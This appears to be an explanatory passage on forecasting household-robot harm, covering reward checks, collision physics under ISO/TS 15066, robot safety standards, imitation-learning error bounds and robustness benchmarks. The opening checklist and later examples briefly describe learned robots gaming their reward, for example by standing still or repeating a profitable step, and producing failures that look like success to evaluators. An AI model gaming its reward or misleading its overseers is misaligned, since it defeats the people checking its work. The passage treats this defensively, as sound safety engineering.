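- For each quantity, try to think of the cheapest way to raise it without producing the event. Ask someone who did not write the score to do the same.
- Work out what the robot would earn by standing still, by stopping halfway, and by repeating one profitable step until time runs out. Compare these totals with the total for finishing the job, and check whether the reward drops at any point along the way.
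- Turn every penalty into a rate of exchange, such as five toys for one collision. For rare events, multiply the penalty by the probability. If nobody would defend the rate aloud, change it.
- Where no rate would be acceptable, use a hard limit. State which part it acts on and which sensor it depends on, then look for ways to get the same result with a different part or out of the sensor's view.
- List what the score leaves out, beginning with whatever is fragile, valuable or alive in the places where the robot will work.
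- If a person or a model will judge success, find out what they can see. Show them staged failures that look like successes, and during training keep comparing their verdicts with a separate measurement.
- If training takes place in a simulator, treat a near-perfect score that comes early as a probable fault in the simulator.
- For imitation, find the few moments in each recording on which success depends, and test those separately. Then look for other purposes that the same recordings would fit.
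- If owners will give the robot its goals after release, write down which instructions it must refuse, and include some that sound harmless.

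## Working out what the robot's body can do

Unlike a forecast based on a robot's objective, a forecast based on its body doesn't depend on the forecaster reading the objective correctly or on training instilling it. The tidying robot's wheels have a top speed, its arm reaches only 0.8 m, and its motors can draw no more power than the battery supplies. Training doesn't change these limits, so they apply whether the policy is good, bad or sabotaged.

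Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021) point out in *From Machine Learning to Robotics* that a robot exchanges energy as well as information with its surroundings, so its actions can have large and lasting effects. They add that a robot's available power and body shape affect what it can learn and which actions it can take. A robot's *envelope* is the range of positions, speeds and forces that its body allows. Anyone can work out most of it from the robot's data sheet with simple arithmetic.

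### Energy, reach and stopping distance

Mass and speed come first because they determine the robot's kinetic energy, or energy of movement, which is half the mass times the square of the speed. The tidying robot has a mass of 40 kg and moves at 1 m/s, so its kinetic energy is ½ × 40 × 1² = 20 joules (J). A 2 kg bag of flour that falls 1 m lands with about the same energy. Halving the robot's mass would reduce the energy to 10 J, but halving its speed would reduce it to 5 J.

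The next step is to work out where the hand can reach. In t seconds the base rolls at most t metres and the arm adds 0.8 m, so after one second the hand must be within 1.8 m of where the shoulder started. After three seconds the hand could be anywhere within 3.8 m of that point, a circle that covers most of a living room, so this bound is only useful over short times.

If the robot is moving at 1 m/s and needs 0.2 seconds to react, it rolls 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 m before the brakes act. If the brakes then slow it by 2 m/s every second, it rolls a further v² ÷ 2a = 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 m, where v is its speed and a is the braking rate. It stops after 0.45 m and 0.7 seconds. In that time, a toddler running towards it at 1.5 m/s covers about a metre. On a wet floor with half the grip, the braking distance doubles and the total stopping distance rises to 0.7 m.

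These calculations can expose a badly chosen safeguard. For example, the separate program slows the robot to 0.3 m/s when a sensor detects something within a metre. If that sensor is at the shoulder and the arm is stretched out in front, the hand is only 0.2 m from the person when the sensor reacts. The robot covers that distance before the brakes act, so the hand reaches the person at full speed. To stop short of someone standing still, the robot needs to start reacting at 1.25 m, which is 0.8 m for the arm's reach plus 0.45 m for stopping.

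The robot's 500 watt-hour battery can power it for five hours at an average draw of 100 watts. In that time it can travel at most 18 km, which hardly restricts it inside a house. The full battery holds 1.8 million joules, 90,000 times the moving robot's kinetic energy of 20 J, and a fire could release much of that energy. The 20 J figure therefore covers only collisions, not other ways the body could do harm.

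### How fast the robot may hit somebody

Whether 20 J hurts depends on how heavy and how soft the two colliding things are. ISO, the international standards body, dealt with this for industrial robots in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Its formula for the highest acceptable contact speed is

v = F / √(μk)

- v is the speed of the robot relative to the person just before contact, in metres per second.
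- F is the largest force permitted on the part of the body in question, in newtons (N).
- k is the stiffness of that part of the body, in newtons per metre.
- μ is the *reduced mass*, which combines the effective mass of the robot, m_R, with that of the body part, m_H: μ = 1 ÷ (1/m_R + 1/m_H).

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the formula by treating the collision as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the person's flesh. After contact, the spring shortens until both masses are moving at the same speed, and the force is greatest at that moment. Conservation of momentum gives the shared speed, and from it the kinetic energy that has gone into the spring, ½μv². A spring pressed with force F stores energy F² ÷ 2k, and setting the two energies equal gives the formula.

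For a blow to the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's constants as a force of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a mass of 40 kg. The 140 N limit applies to sustained pressure. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows twice as much on most parts of the body, because tissue tolerates a brief load better, so the limit here is 280 N. The tidying robot also weighs 40 kg, so μ is 20 kg. The stiffness is 25,000 N/m, and √(20 × 25,000) is about 707. The speed limit is therefore 280 ÷ 707, or about 0.40 m/s.

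The robot's top speed is two and a half times that. At 1 m/s, the force on the chest would peak at 707 N, and in the same model the peak comes 0.044 seconds after first contact. The robot needs 0.2 seconds to react, and even the 0.073 seconds π0 takes to produce a chunk of movements would be too long. The force of the blow therefore depends on the robot's speed before contact.

One input, the robot's effective mass, is a matter of judgement. The specification offers a shortcut, which is to take half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the mass of whatever it is carrying. This suits an arm on a fixed base, whose lower parts hardly move. A rolling robot moves with its whole mass, so 40 kg is the safer figure for the tidying robot, although the shortcut would raise its speed limit to 0.48 m/s. Zanella and colleagues prefer to calculate the effective mass for each pose and direction of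 contact. They find that the shortcut usually gives speeds that are too cautious, but in some poses it permits speeds that are too high.

They also criticise how the specification treats people who cannot move away. If the robot pins somebody against a wall, the specification goes back to the lower force of 140 N, which gives a speed limit of 140 ÷ 707 = 0.20 m/s, but the calculation still lets the chest recoil as if the wall were not there. Zanella and colleagues would treat the pinned person's mass as infinite, so that μ is the robot's 40 kg and the limit falls to 0.14 m/s.

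The tidying robot's limit for contact with the face is 0.12 m/s, because the face is more delicate. This assumes a maximum force of 65 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 4.4 kg, and the maximum force is not doubled for brief impacts. A robot that cannot detect which part of a person it might hit has to keep to the lowest limit. For the Franka Panda, a light arm common in laboratories, Zanella and colleagues calculate an average limit of about 1.5 m/s for brief contact with the chest. If the body part is unknown, the limit drops to 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if the arm might pin somebody.

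### Whose pain the limits describe

The limits mark roughly where pain begins, on the reasoning that pain starts well before injury. Many of them are based on a study at the University of Mainz, paid for by the German accident insurers' association, DGUV. The summary in DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* describes 100 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metal workers. A machine pressed a probe against 29 places on their bodies with slowly increasing force until they felt pain. Their sensitivity varied widely. On the pad of the index finger, for example, the most sensitive tenth felt pain at 35 N or less, and the least sensitive tenth only at 102 N or more. DGUV considers the thresholds safe for healthy people but warns against applying them directly to people who are ill.

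According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the Mainz study of those volunteers produced only the specification's pressure limits, which apply when a fairly sharp part clamps the body. The limits for blunt contact, including the 140 N in the chest calculation, were provisional estimates from older literature. To replace them, the paper's researchers tested 112 people of working age, using a slow press and a swinging pendulum. Men and women had different thresholds in some parts of the body. The team left out the neck muscle because its doctors considered blows there too dangerous. It did not test the chest muscle on women, out of respect for their privacy, so there is less evidence for women on blows to the chest, the standard worked example.

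Neither study included children, and putting a child's mass into the formula makes the speed limit less safe. With an effective mass of 8 kg for a toddler and adult values for everything else, the limit for the chest rises from 0.40 to 0.69 m/s. The calculation is correct, because the robot pushes a light body away more easily and so compresses it less, but it doesn't account for the child then falling over.

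### How ISO 10218 took over the rules

ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in February 2025 and moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into it. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including tools and workpieces. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, puts the contact limits in an "informative" annex, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. The main text does set requirements for limiting power and force and for checking the biomechanical limits. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Machine Design expects ISO/TS 15066 to eventually become a standard in its own right.

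The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative, because the same arm may be harmless with one tool and dangerous with another. This fits the physics better than the old label did, and it means a buyer cannot infer from a product's name that people may safely stand beside it.

ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that the public cannot freely enter and where the people near the robot are working adults. Part 2 excludes consumer products and service robots, so it does not cover the tidying robot. The robot's maker can use the contact limits as a reference but cannot claim that meeting them makes the robot safe in a home.

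### Design choices that shrink the envelope

A lighter arm is the most direct improvement. If the tidying robot stands still and moves only its arm, with 4 kg of moving parts and a half-kilogram cup in the hand, the specification's shortcut gives an effective mass of 2.5 kg. The speed limit for the chest then rises to about 1.15 m/s, nearly three times the limit for the rolling robot. However, a thin, light arm is weaker and bends under a heavy load.

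Designers can also soften the contact with a foam cover, which acts as a second spring in series with the flesh. If the foam is as stiff as the chest, the two together are half as stiff as the chest alone. The speed limit then rises by a factor of √2, from 0.40 to 0.56 m/s, as long as the foam is not fully compressed. Springs in the joints have a similar effect, but they make the hand less steady and can suddenly release stored energy.

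Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm yield to a push as a lighter arm would, which allows higher speeds under the same formula. The arm yields this way only while the controller works and reacts quickly enough. For the 2.5 kg arm, the force on a chest peaks about 15 milliseconds after contact.

*Torque*, or turning force, limits how hard the robot can push. If each shoulder joint can exert at most 32 newton-metres, the hand can push sideways with 32 ÷ 0.8 = 40 N when the arm is stretched out to 0.8 m. At 0.2 m from the shoulder, the same joint produces 160 N, so somebody trapped close to the robot's body is in more danger than somebody at arm's length. Halving the torque would halve both forces, but the 4 kg arm needs about 16 newton-metres just to hold itself out straight, so it would have none left for lifting. A torque limit also does little to soften a blow,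 because the arm already has its energy when it hits.

Speed caps work well, but they make tasks take longer. At 0.3 m/s the tidying robot has 1.8 J of kinetic energy instead of 20 J and stops within about 8 cm. It would press on a chest with a peak force of 212 N, which is below the limit for the chest but too high for a face. A 10 m trip down the hall takes 33 seconds instead of 10. Zanella and colleagues found that an arm that always stays within the limit for the face moves at less than a tenth of the speed that would be safe for most other parts of the body.

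Fences keep people out, so a factory arm can run at full speed and full force, but they also rule out any job that the robot and a person do together. In a home, a stair gate keeps the robot off the stairs, but also prevents it from working on the upper floor. Scanners that slow the robot when somebody comes near let it move faster the rest of the time, but safety then depends on what the scanners can detect.

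### Limits in hardware and limits in software

A data sheet that gives a top speed of 1 m/s doesn't show what enforces that limit. The gears may be unable to turn the wheels any faster, or the motors may be capable of 2 m/s but limited by a number in a settings file. In the second case, an update, a technician's mistake or an intruder could restore the full speed. The table shows the consequences for the tidying robot, assuming the same brakes in each case.

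| | Slow mode, 0.3 m/s | Stated top speed, 1 m/s | If the motors allow 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy | 1.8 J | 20 J | 80 J |
| Furthest the hand can be from the shoulder's starting point after one second | 1.1 m | 1.8 m | 2.8 m |
| Stopping distance | 0.08 m | 0.45 m | 1.4 m |
| Peak force on a chest | 212 N | 707 N | 1,414 N |

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), Part 1 of the standard, has separate clauses for limiting movement by mechanical, electro-mechanical and software means. It also introduces Class I, for robots so weak that their safety functions can meet a lower reliability requirement. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain the conditions for this class. The moving parts, including the base if it moves, weigh at most 10 kg, no point on the tool can exceed 0.25 m/s, and the arm cannot press with more than 50 N.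 These limits apply to the most the machine could do with its safety functions ignored, so a manufacturer cannot get a strong robot into Class I by capping its speed in software. The standard does not cover homes, but even if it did, the tidying robot would not qualify for Class I because it has four times the permitted mass and speed.

The 50 N is lower than every force limit in ISO/TS 15066, but a Class I robot can still cause pain. Half of the Mainz team's volunteers felt pain at the chewing muscle at 15 N or less, according to DGUV's summary. This contradicts Ferraro and colleagues' justification for the 50 N, which is that it lies below the onset of pain everywhere the team tested.

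A software limit that runs separately from the learned policy still counts as a hard limit, but it can occasionally fail. For robots outside Class I, one option in the new standard is to keep the rate of dangerous failures in a safety function below 4.43 per ten million hours. At that rate, there would be one failure in about 2.3 million hours. The risk seems negligible for a single robot, but a fleet of 10,000, each working two hours a day, runs for 7.3 million hours a year and could have about three such failures. Each would matter only if the robot needed the limit before someone noticed the fault. A speed limit set by the gears has no comparable failure rate, so a forecaster should ask the maker for both the software and hardware limits, and expect only the hardware limits to be sure to hold after the next update.

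### Objects, doors and stairs

So far the calculations cover only harm from the robot's own movement. Much of the harm a tidying robot could do in a home would come indirectly, through other objects.

Anything the robot picks up changes what its body can do. A 1 m broom more than doubles its reach, and a toy it throws travels outside the circle it can reach. A sharp object concentrates the force. A 20 N push over a contact area of 1 cm² produces a pressure of 20 N/cm², while the same push through a 1 mm² skewer tip produces 2,000 N/cm². Zanella and colleagues put the pressure under a needle at more than 1,000 N/cm² and under a foam ball at less than 50 N/cm². The introduction to Part 2 of ISO 10218 describes a small hot metal bolt as a more dangerous load than a large box of paper tissues. DGUV applies the contact limits to the tool and the workpiece as well as to the arm.

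An engineer can check each of the few workpieces that a factory arm will handle, but the maker of a tidying robot does not know what people will leave on the floor. The maker could restrict what the robot can pick up by fitting a gripper that opens only 6 cm, or one that cannot hold more than 300 g. The weight limit would exclude a cast-iron pan but not a kitchen knife.

The robot's surroundings can also supply energy that the robot doesn't have. A light push on the knob of an electric cooker can switch on a 2-kilowatt ring, which gives off 120,000 J in a minute, or 6,000 times the robot's kinetic energy at full speed. If the robot rolls off the top step and falls 2.5 m to the floor below, gravity adds about 980 J. Opening the front door takes hardly any energy and may let a toddler out into the road. In all these cases the robot stays within its own limits for speed and force, so knowing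 those limits does not help to predict the harm.

A forecaster also has to consider the rooms the robot will work in. Knowing the robot's physical limits, they can walk through the home and list every switch, handle, ledge and container its hand can reach, and the worst that could result from moving each one. This works for one kitchen, but a manufacturer has to do it for all its customers' kitchens and can only rely on assumptions about them.

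### Robots that fall when the power goes off

For most machines, cutting the power is a last resort that always works. The tidying robot stays upright without power because it stands on a wide wheeled base, but a robot that balances on two legs needs its motors to keep standing. If a two-legged robot had the same mass as the tidying robot and its centre of mass dropped 0.7 m when it collapsed, the fall would release about 275 J, nearly 14 times the tidying robot's kinetic energy at top speed. The two-legged robot could also fall in any direction.

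Engineers can make a legged robot crouch before an emergency stop cuts its power. But a controlled crouch requires power, working sensors and a working balance controller. In many legged robots that controller is a learned policy, so the emergency stop depends on the software it was supposed to protect people from.

Existing industrial standards do not deal with robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". ISO gave this gap as its reason for starting a new standard, ISO 25785-1, and pointed out that such robots were already in use. The new standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers legged, wheeled and other robots of this kind. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, a fairly early stage at which national standards bodies comment on the text. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta,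 a company in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. A European project to adopt the standard began in January 2026.

Even when finished, the standard will apply only to workplaces that the public cannot freely enter. For humanoids in homes, ISO refers makers to other standards, such as ISO 13482. The standard also excludes loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal and acids. A separate second part is planned on installing such robots for particular jobs. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety and fewer on standards, which lag behind the technology.

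### A robot vacuum and a humanoid

How much the envelope reveals depends on how much the body can do. The figures below are invented but realistic.

| | Robot vacuum | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4 kg | 60 kg |
| Top speed | 0.3 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Kinetic energy | 0.18 J | 67.5 J |
| Highest point it can touch | 0.1 m | 2 m |
| Motors that move it | 2 | 30 |
| Can grasp and carry things | No | Yes |

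Most questions about the vacuum can be answered from its body. It cannot reach a cooker, open a door or pick up a knife. It moves at 0.3 m/s, which is acceptable if it hits an ankle, because the constants for the lower leg allow about 0.54 m/s. That speed is too high if it hits the face of a baby lying on the rug, because even the adult limit for the face would be only 0.16 m/s. The vacuum can also pull a lamp off a table by its cable, or fall down the stairs. A careful person could list nearly everything of this kind in an afternoon.

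A humanoid can do most things that a person of its size can do with their hands. People want humanoids for this reason, but it also means that the robot's physical limits rule out very little of what it might do inside a house. Legs strong enough to carry it are also strong enough to kick, as a Unitree G1 humanoid has done. The events its body does rule out, such as lifting a car or crossing the street in half a second, are not the ones people were worried about.

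Calo (2011), in *Open Robotics*, drew a related distinction between closed robots, which have a set function and run only the maker's software, and open robots, which have no set function and accept software and parts from others. His example of a closed robot was the Roomba vacuum, though its maker, iRobot, eventually released a programmable version under pressure from customers. A Roomba's wheels and low casing still limit what it can do after its owner reprograms it. A humanoid is closed only as long as its software is, and if its policy accepts instructions in ordinary language, each new instruction can give it a new function.

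### Options that nobody can list

The humanoid adds the problem that Yudkowsky (2015) describes in *Cognitive uncontainability*. An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot predict precisely what it can and cannot do there. For a beginner, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board, because the beginner cannot imagine all the moves it might find. But it is containable outside the game, since the beginner knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over.

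In a rich domain, a program may search among options that the people watching it would not think of, even if it is less capable than they are. The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows and the arm that wedged a box between its disabled fingers are examples. In a narrow domain such as noughts and crosses, anyone who knows the basic strategy can follow everything that even a perfect player might do, and draw.

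Yudkowsky calls uncontainability strong if the agent's strategy depends on facts the observers don't know, so that they would not recognise it as a solution even if they saw it in advance. His example is showing someone from the eleventh century a sketch of an air conditioner. This stronger notion hardly applies to present household robots, because people understand the flipped brick and the wedged box as soon as they see them, even though they did not think of them beforehand.

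The number of possible movements is a poor measure of how rich a domain is. If each motor can turn forwards, turn backwards or stay still, the vacuum's two motors give it 3² = 9 choices at any moment, and the humanoid's thirty give it 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion. But even the vacuum can take an astronomical number of paths through a room, and nearly all of them have the same outcome, a clean floor and a flat battery. A humanoid is hard to contain because its movements can lead to so many different outcomes, and each object in the room that it can use adds more.

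A physical bound applies without anyone having to list the robot's possible strategies. A 40 kg robot that cannot exceed 1 m/s on a level floor cannot have more than 20 J of kinetic energy from rolling, whether it drives forwards, backwards or in some way its designers never imagined. The bound therefore holds even in an uncontainable domain, but only for harms that depend on the bounded quantity. Turning on the cooker takes almost no force, so no useful limit on force will prevent it, and someone has to identify that hazard in advance.

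For harms of that second kind, makers and owners can limit what the robot is able to do. Roy and colleagues observe that many robots have succeeded because people could restrict their surroundings and tasks. A locked cooker, a stair gate and a gripper too small for a door handle each prevent a whole group of outcomes, including ones that nobody had listed. Each also removes an ability that a customer might have paid for, such as starting dinner or letting the dog out.

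## Judging how the robot will act outside its training data

A robot's learned policy determines what it does, within its physical limits. Its makers know how the policy behaved in training and in their own tests, but customers will use the robot in homes where it was neither trained nor tested.

Marino and Tamburrini (2006) argue in *Learning robots and human responsibility* that makers may be unable to write a user manual that guarantees how a learning robot will behave under "normal operational conditions", because learning theory does not let them predict exactly what the robot will do in use. In *Learning robots interacting with humans*, Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008) attribute this difficulty to "background hypotheses", assumptions that learning depends on to succeed but that remain conjectures.

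### What learning theory guarantees

The guarantee that Marino and Tamburrini examine is called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. Suppose a program has to learn a rule that tells toys from other objects. It receives n labelled examples, drawn independently from one fixed source. From a set Π of |Π| candidate rules, it picks one that gets all the examples right. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, that rule satisfies

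error ≤ ln(|Π| / δ) / n

The error is the chance of a wrong answer on a new example from the same source, and δ is the chance that the training examples were misleading.

A rule with an error above some value ε has at most a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of getting all n examples right, which is less than e^(−εn). There are at most |Π| such rules, so the chance that at least one of them gets every example right is below |Π| × e^(−εn). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ at 1%, the error is at most ln(100,000) ÷ 10,000, or about 0.12%.

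Some of Marino and Tamburrini's objections matter less for today's large networks. They point out that some simple kinds of rule, such as "either A and B, or C and D", are provably not PAC-learnable. But that result applies to programs that must express what they learn in the same form as the rule, and a network doesn't have to. They also object that the theory assumes correct examples, but Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, deliberately train a general-purpose robot policy on failed and clumsy runs as well as good ones, with labels that mark each run's quality.

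The formula has become less useful as networks have grown. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a bound of the same form for imitation, in which n counts whole demonstrations because the steps within one are not independent. A network with three billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 48 billion possible settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 33 billion. If we cut π0's 10,000 hours of recordings into one-minute demonstrations, n is 600,000. The formula then limits the error rate to about 55,000, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Networks of this size do far better in practice, so the result isn't evidence against them, but it can't support a promise in a manual.

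Whatever the size of the network, the guarantee limits how often errors happen but not how bad they are. If the tidying robot handles 10,000 objects with an error rate of 0.12%, it misjudges 12 of them. Those 12 could all be socks, or one could be a hamster, and the guarantee would hold in both cases.

The other lasting objection is to the phrase "from the same source". Makers usually test a policy on recordings they kept out of training, but if they made all their recordings in homes without pets, the test recordings contain no pets either. Relying on a good result then means assuming that the recordings represent the homes where the robot will work. Marino and Tamburrini consider this assumption as hard to justify as any inference from past cases to future ones, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of induction. Santoro and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning also relies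 on assumptions about the environment. For a robot trained in simulation, many of those assumptions are in the simulator's code.

The practical task is to find out which assumptions a particular policy depends on, and how the robot acts when they fail. Manufacturers don't need to solve the problem of induction before selling a robot, just as they don't for other products.

### How one mistake leads to others

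A robot's errors can compound because its commands affect what it sees next. By contrast, a program that sorts photographs can mistake a tiger for a dog without affecting the next photograph. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a robot's influence on its own inputs breaks the usual assumption that examples are independent and come from one fixed source.

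Suppose the tidying robot has learned by imitation and has a 0.1% chance of a wrong command at each step in situations like those in the recordings. Over a 500-step job, the chance that it makes no mistake is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one mistake is about 39%.

If each wrong command affected only its own step, the robot would get half a step wrong per job on average. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, a mistake takes the robot into a situation that no recording covers, and it then gets every later step wrong. A mistake at step 100 of 500 ruins the remaining 400 steps. On average, the robot then gets about 107 of the 500 steps wrong. Doubling the job to 1,000 steps more than triples that number, to about 368.

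Their general limit is

J(robot) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the average total cost of a run, T is the number of steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε is the error rate in the situations the expert met. Here T²ε is 500² × 0.001 = 250. The figure of 107 is lower because the formula rounds up generously, but for small error rates the cost really can grow with the square of the length.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell prove a better limit:

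J(robot) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

The new quantity, u, is the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The formula comes from supposing that the robot controls the first part of the job and the expert finishes it. If the handover moves one step later, the robot chooses that step instead of the expert. This adds at most u to the cost if their choices differ, which happens with an average probability of ε, and nothing if they are the same. After T such moves, the robot controls the whole job, and the extra cost is at most uTε on average. If u is 5, this limit is 2.5 for 500 steps and 5 for 1,000.

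In this formula, however, ε is the error rate in the situations that the robot gets itself into. Ordinary imitation does not train for those. The DAgger method (short for "dataset aggregation") does:

1. An expert demonstrates the job, and a program trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The robot runs this policy and drifts into situations of its own making.
3. The expert states what the right command would have been in each of them.
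4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy.
5. The team repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the policy that does best in a separate check.

Corrections help only if the robot can recover from its mistakes. If the robot knocks over a plastic cup, an expert who takes over can stand the cup up again, so u is small. If the robot smashes a glass, the job may be impossible to finish. In that case u can be as large as the rest of the job, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

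Later work showed that the outcome depends heavily on details of training. Foster and colleagues prove that plain imitation can also achieve linear growth if training scores the policy by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Their proof assumes that the expert always responds the same way to the same situation. The result suits actions that a policy can match exactly, such as moves in a game, but a policy can only approximate motor commands, which are continuous.

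When a robot's commands are continuous, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the machine settles down after a disturbance, as *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves. This is because the demonstrations may fit two different machines, and corrections that steady one may unsettle the other. For example, a deviation that grows by 2% at every step is about 20,000 times as large after 500 steps, so 0.01 mm becomes 20 cm.

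Their result covers smooth policies that choose one command at a time, so it does not apply to many current policies. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that issuing commands in sufficiently long chunks prevents the exponential growth in error if the machine is stable by itself. Many robot arms are, because a simple controller in the joints holds them to the commanded position. For less stable machines, it helps to add small random disturbances while the expert demonstrates, so that the recordings also contain corrections. To judge how a policy will handle its own mistakes, a forecaster should therefore ask how the maker collected the data, as well as how much there is.

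### Changing one thing at a time

Errors can compound until the robot fails at its task, even in a familiar room. Researchers study unfamiliar conditions by deliberately changing something and counting how often the robot still succeeds.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 10,030 altered versions of the simulated table-top jobs in the standard LIBERO set. The changes included moving the camera up to twice as far away or turning it by 2 to 10 degrees, starting the arm in a different pose, changing the lighting, rewording the instruction, moving the target and adding stray objects. The vision-language-action model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of the original jobs but 37.2% of those with a new starting pose. The success rate of another model, π0, fell from 94.2% to 6.6% with a new starting pose and to 15.8% with a changed camera.

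Two policies show how much the field has progressed. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes MCF-Proto, which expresses its movements relative to what it sees instead of in fixed room coordinates. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a *world-action model*, a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | MCF-Proto (May 2026) | ΔWAM (October 2026) |
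|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 59.7 | 69.7 | 60.9 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 66.0 | 96.2 |
| Wording | 81.5 | 80.1 | 91.2 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 98.3 | 86.8 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 82.1 | 58.4 |

ΔWAM handles changes in the starting pose almost perfectly, but it handles moved objects worse than the older model does. Another policy, from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), succeeds just as often when the instruction is reworded, but changing the camera cuts its success rate from 88.6% to 9.8%. Because policies differ in which changes they handle badly, a buyer can learn little about one product from tests of another, and an average over all the changes can hide a near-total failure on one of them.

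Changes also interact. Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT and found that the policy did worse than it would have if the two changes had acted independently. *VLA-GAUGE* reports earlier experiments in which a policy succeeded under each change alone but failed when the changes were combined. Seven kinds of change make 21 pairs, and a living room in the evening may differ from the recordings in all seven ways.

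Most of these tests take place in simulators, but some evidence suggests that their results carry over to real robots. *Colosseum V2* (2026) found a strong correlation between its simulated results and real ones. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) followed about 196,000 simulated runs with 200 on a real Franka arm, using two policies and two tasks, with ten runs for each condition. Under normal conditions, the policy π0.5 succeeded every time. When the researchers moved the target slightly and put another object in its old place, π0.5 succeeded in only one of ten attempts to pick up and place the target, and in none of its attempts to slide it across the table. Blacking out the fixed camera had a similar effect, even though the wrist camera still worked.

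How much a change matters also depends on the task. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested a real robot with camera positions not used in training. A standard method hung headphones on a stand in 5 of 30 attempts, and the paper's improved method did so in 14. The improved method succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid, which is larger and easier to find by touch.

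### Failures that look like success

All failures count equally in a success rate, even though some are harder to notice than others. When a robot misses a cup and stops, somebody can see that it has failed and help it. But a robot may also carry out the wrong action smoothly, and a person in the room may not notice until afterwards.

Fei and colleagues found this kind of failure in OpenVLA-OFT. Rewording its instructions hardly affected the policy's performance, because the words had little influence on what it did rather than because it understood language well. When they gave it no instruction at all, it did about as well as before on one set of tasks. When they told it to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero, and it tended to go for the soup.

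*LIBERO-VPro* found a similar habit in vision. In simulation, covering the target in the camera images, partly or completely, lowered π0.5's success rate only from 97% to 93%. The policy could manage without seeing the target because it was usually in the same place. Stray objects of the same colour or shape also had little effect. But when a different object was in the target's usual place, success fell to 22%, and the gripper often went to that object.

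Policies can also continue a task after a step has failed. In *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a robot failed to grasp a bowl and then moved its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate.

*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common each kind of failure is, based on 193 failed runs of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a recent vision-language-action model, in simulated kitchens. In an estimated 53% of failures, the robot chose correctly but could not carry out the movement. In an estimated 24%, it chose the wrong target. For example, it turned the front-left knob when asked to turn on the rear-left burner, and it took a knife when asked for a tool to peel a cucumber, leaving the peeler in the drawer. In an estimated 19%, it lost track of what it had already done.

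These percentages apply to one policy in one simulator, but they show why a forecaster needs more than a success rate. Dropping a peeler usually does little harm, but turning the wrong stove knob heats whatever is on that burner. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) sorts failures into ten kinds, including stopping halfway, confusing two objects, confusing two tasks and colliding with something. A maker who records failures this way can at least see which ones a customer would notice.

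Shen and colleagues also tried a remedy, in which GPT-6 Astra watched the robot's cameras and stepped in when the robot chose the wrong target or stopped making progress. Over 200 scenes, the success rate rose from 57.5% to 70.5%. With the supervisor, the robot succeeded in 37 of the 85 scenes where it had failed alone, but failed in 11 of the 115 where it had succeeded, so the policy and supervisor need to be tested together.

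### What broader training achieves

Training on more varied data helps, sometimes a lot. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful runs with randomly varied conditions in the simulator and used them to train a version of OpenVLA-OFT further. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. Randomisation may not help equally with every condition it varies, so a maker who reports having randomised a condition still has to show test results for it.

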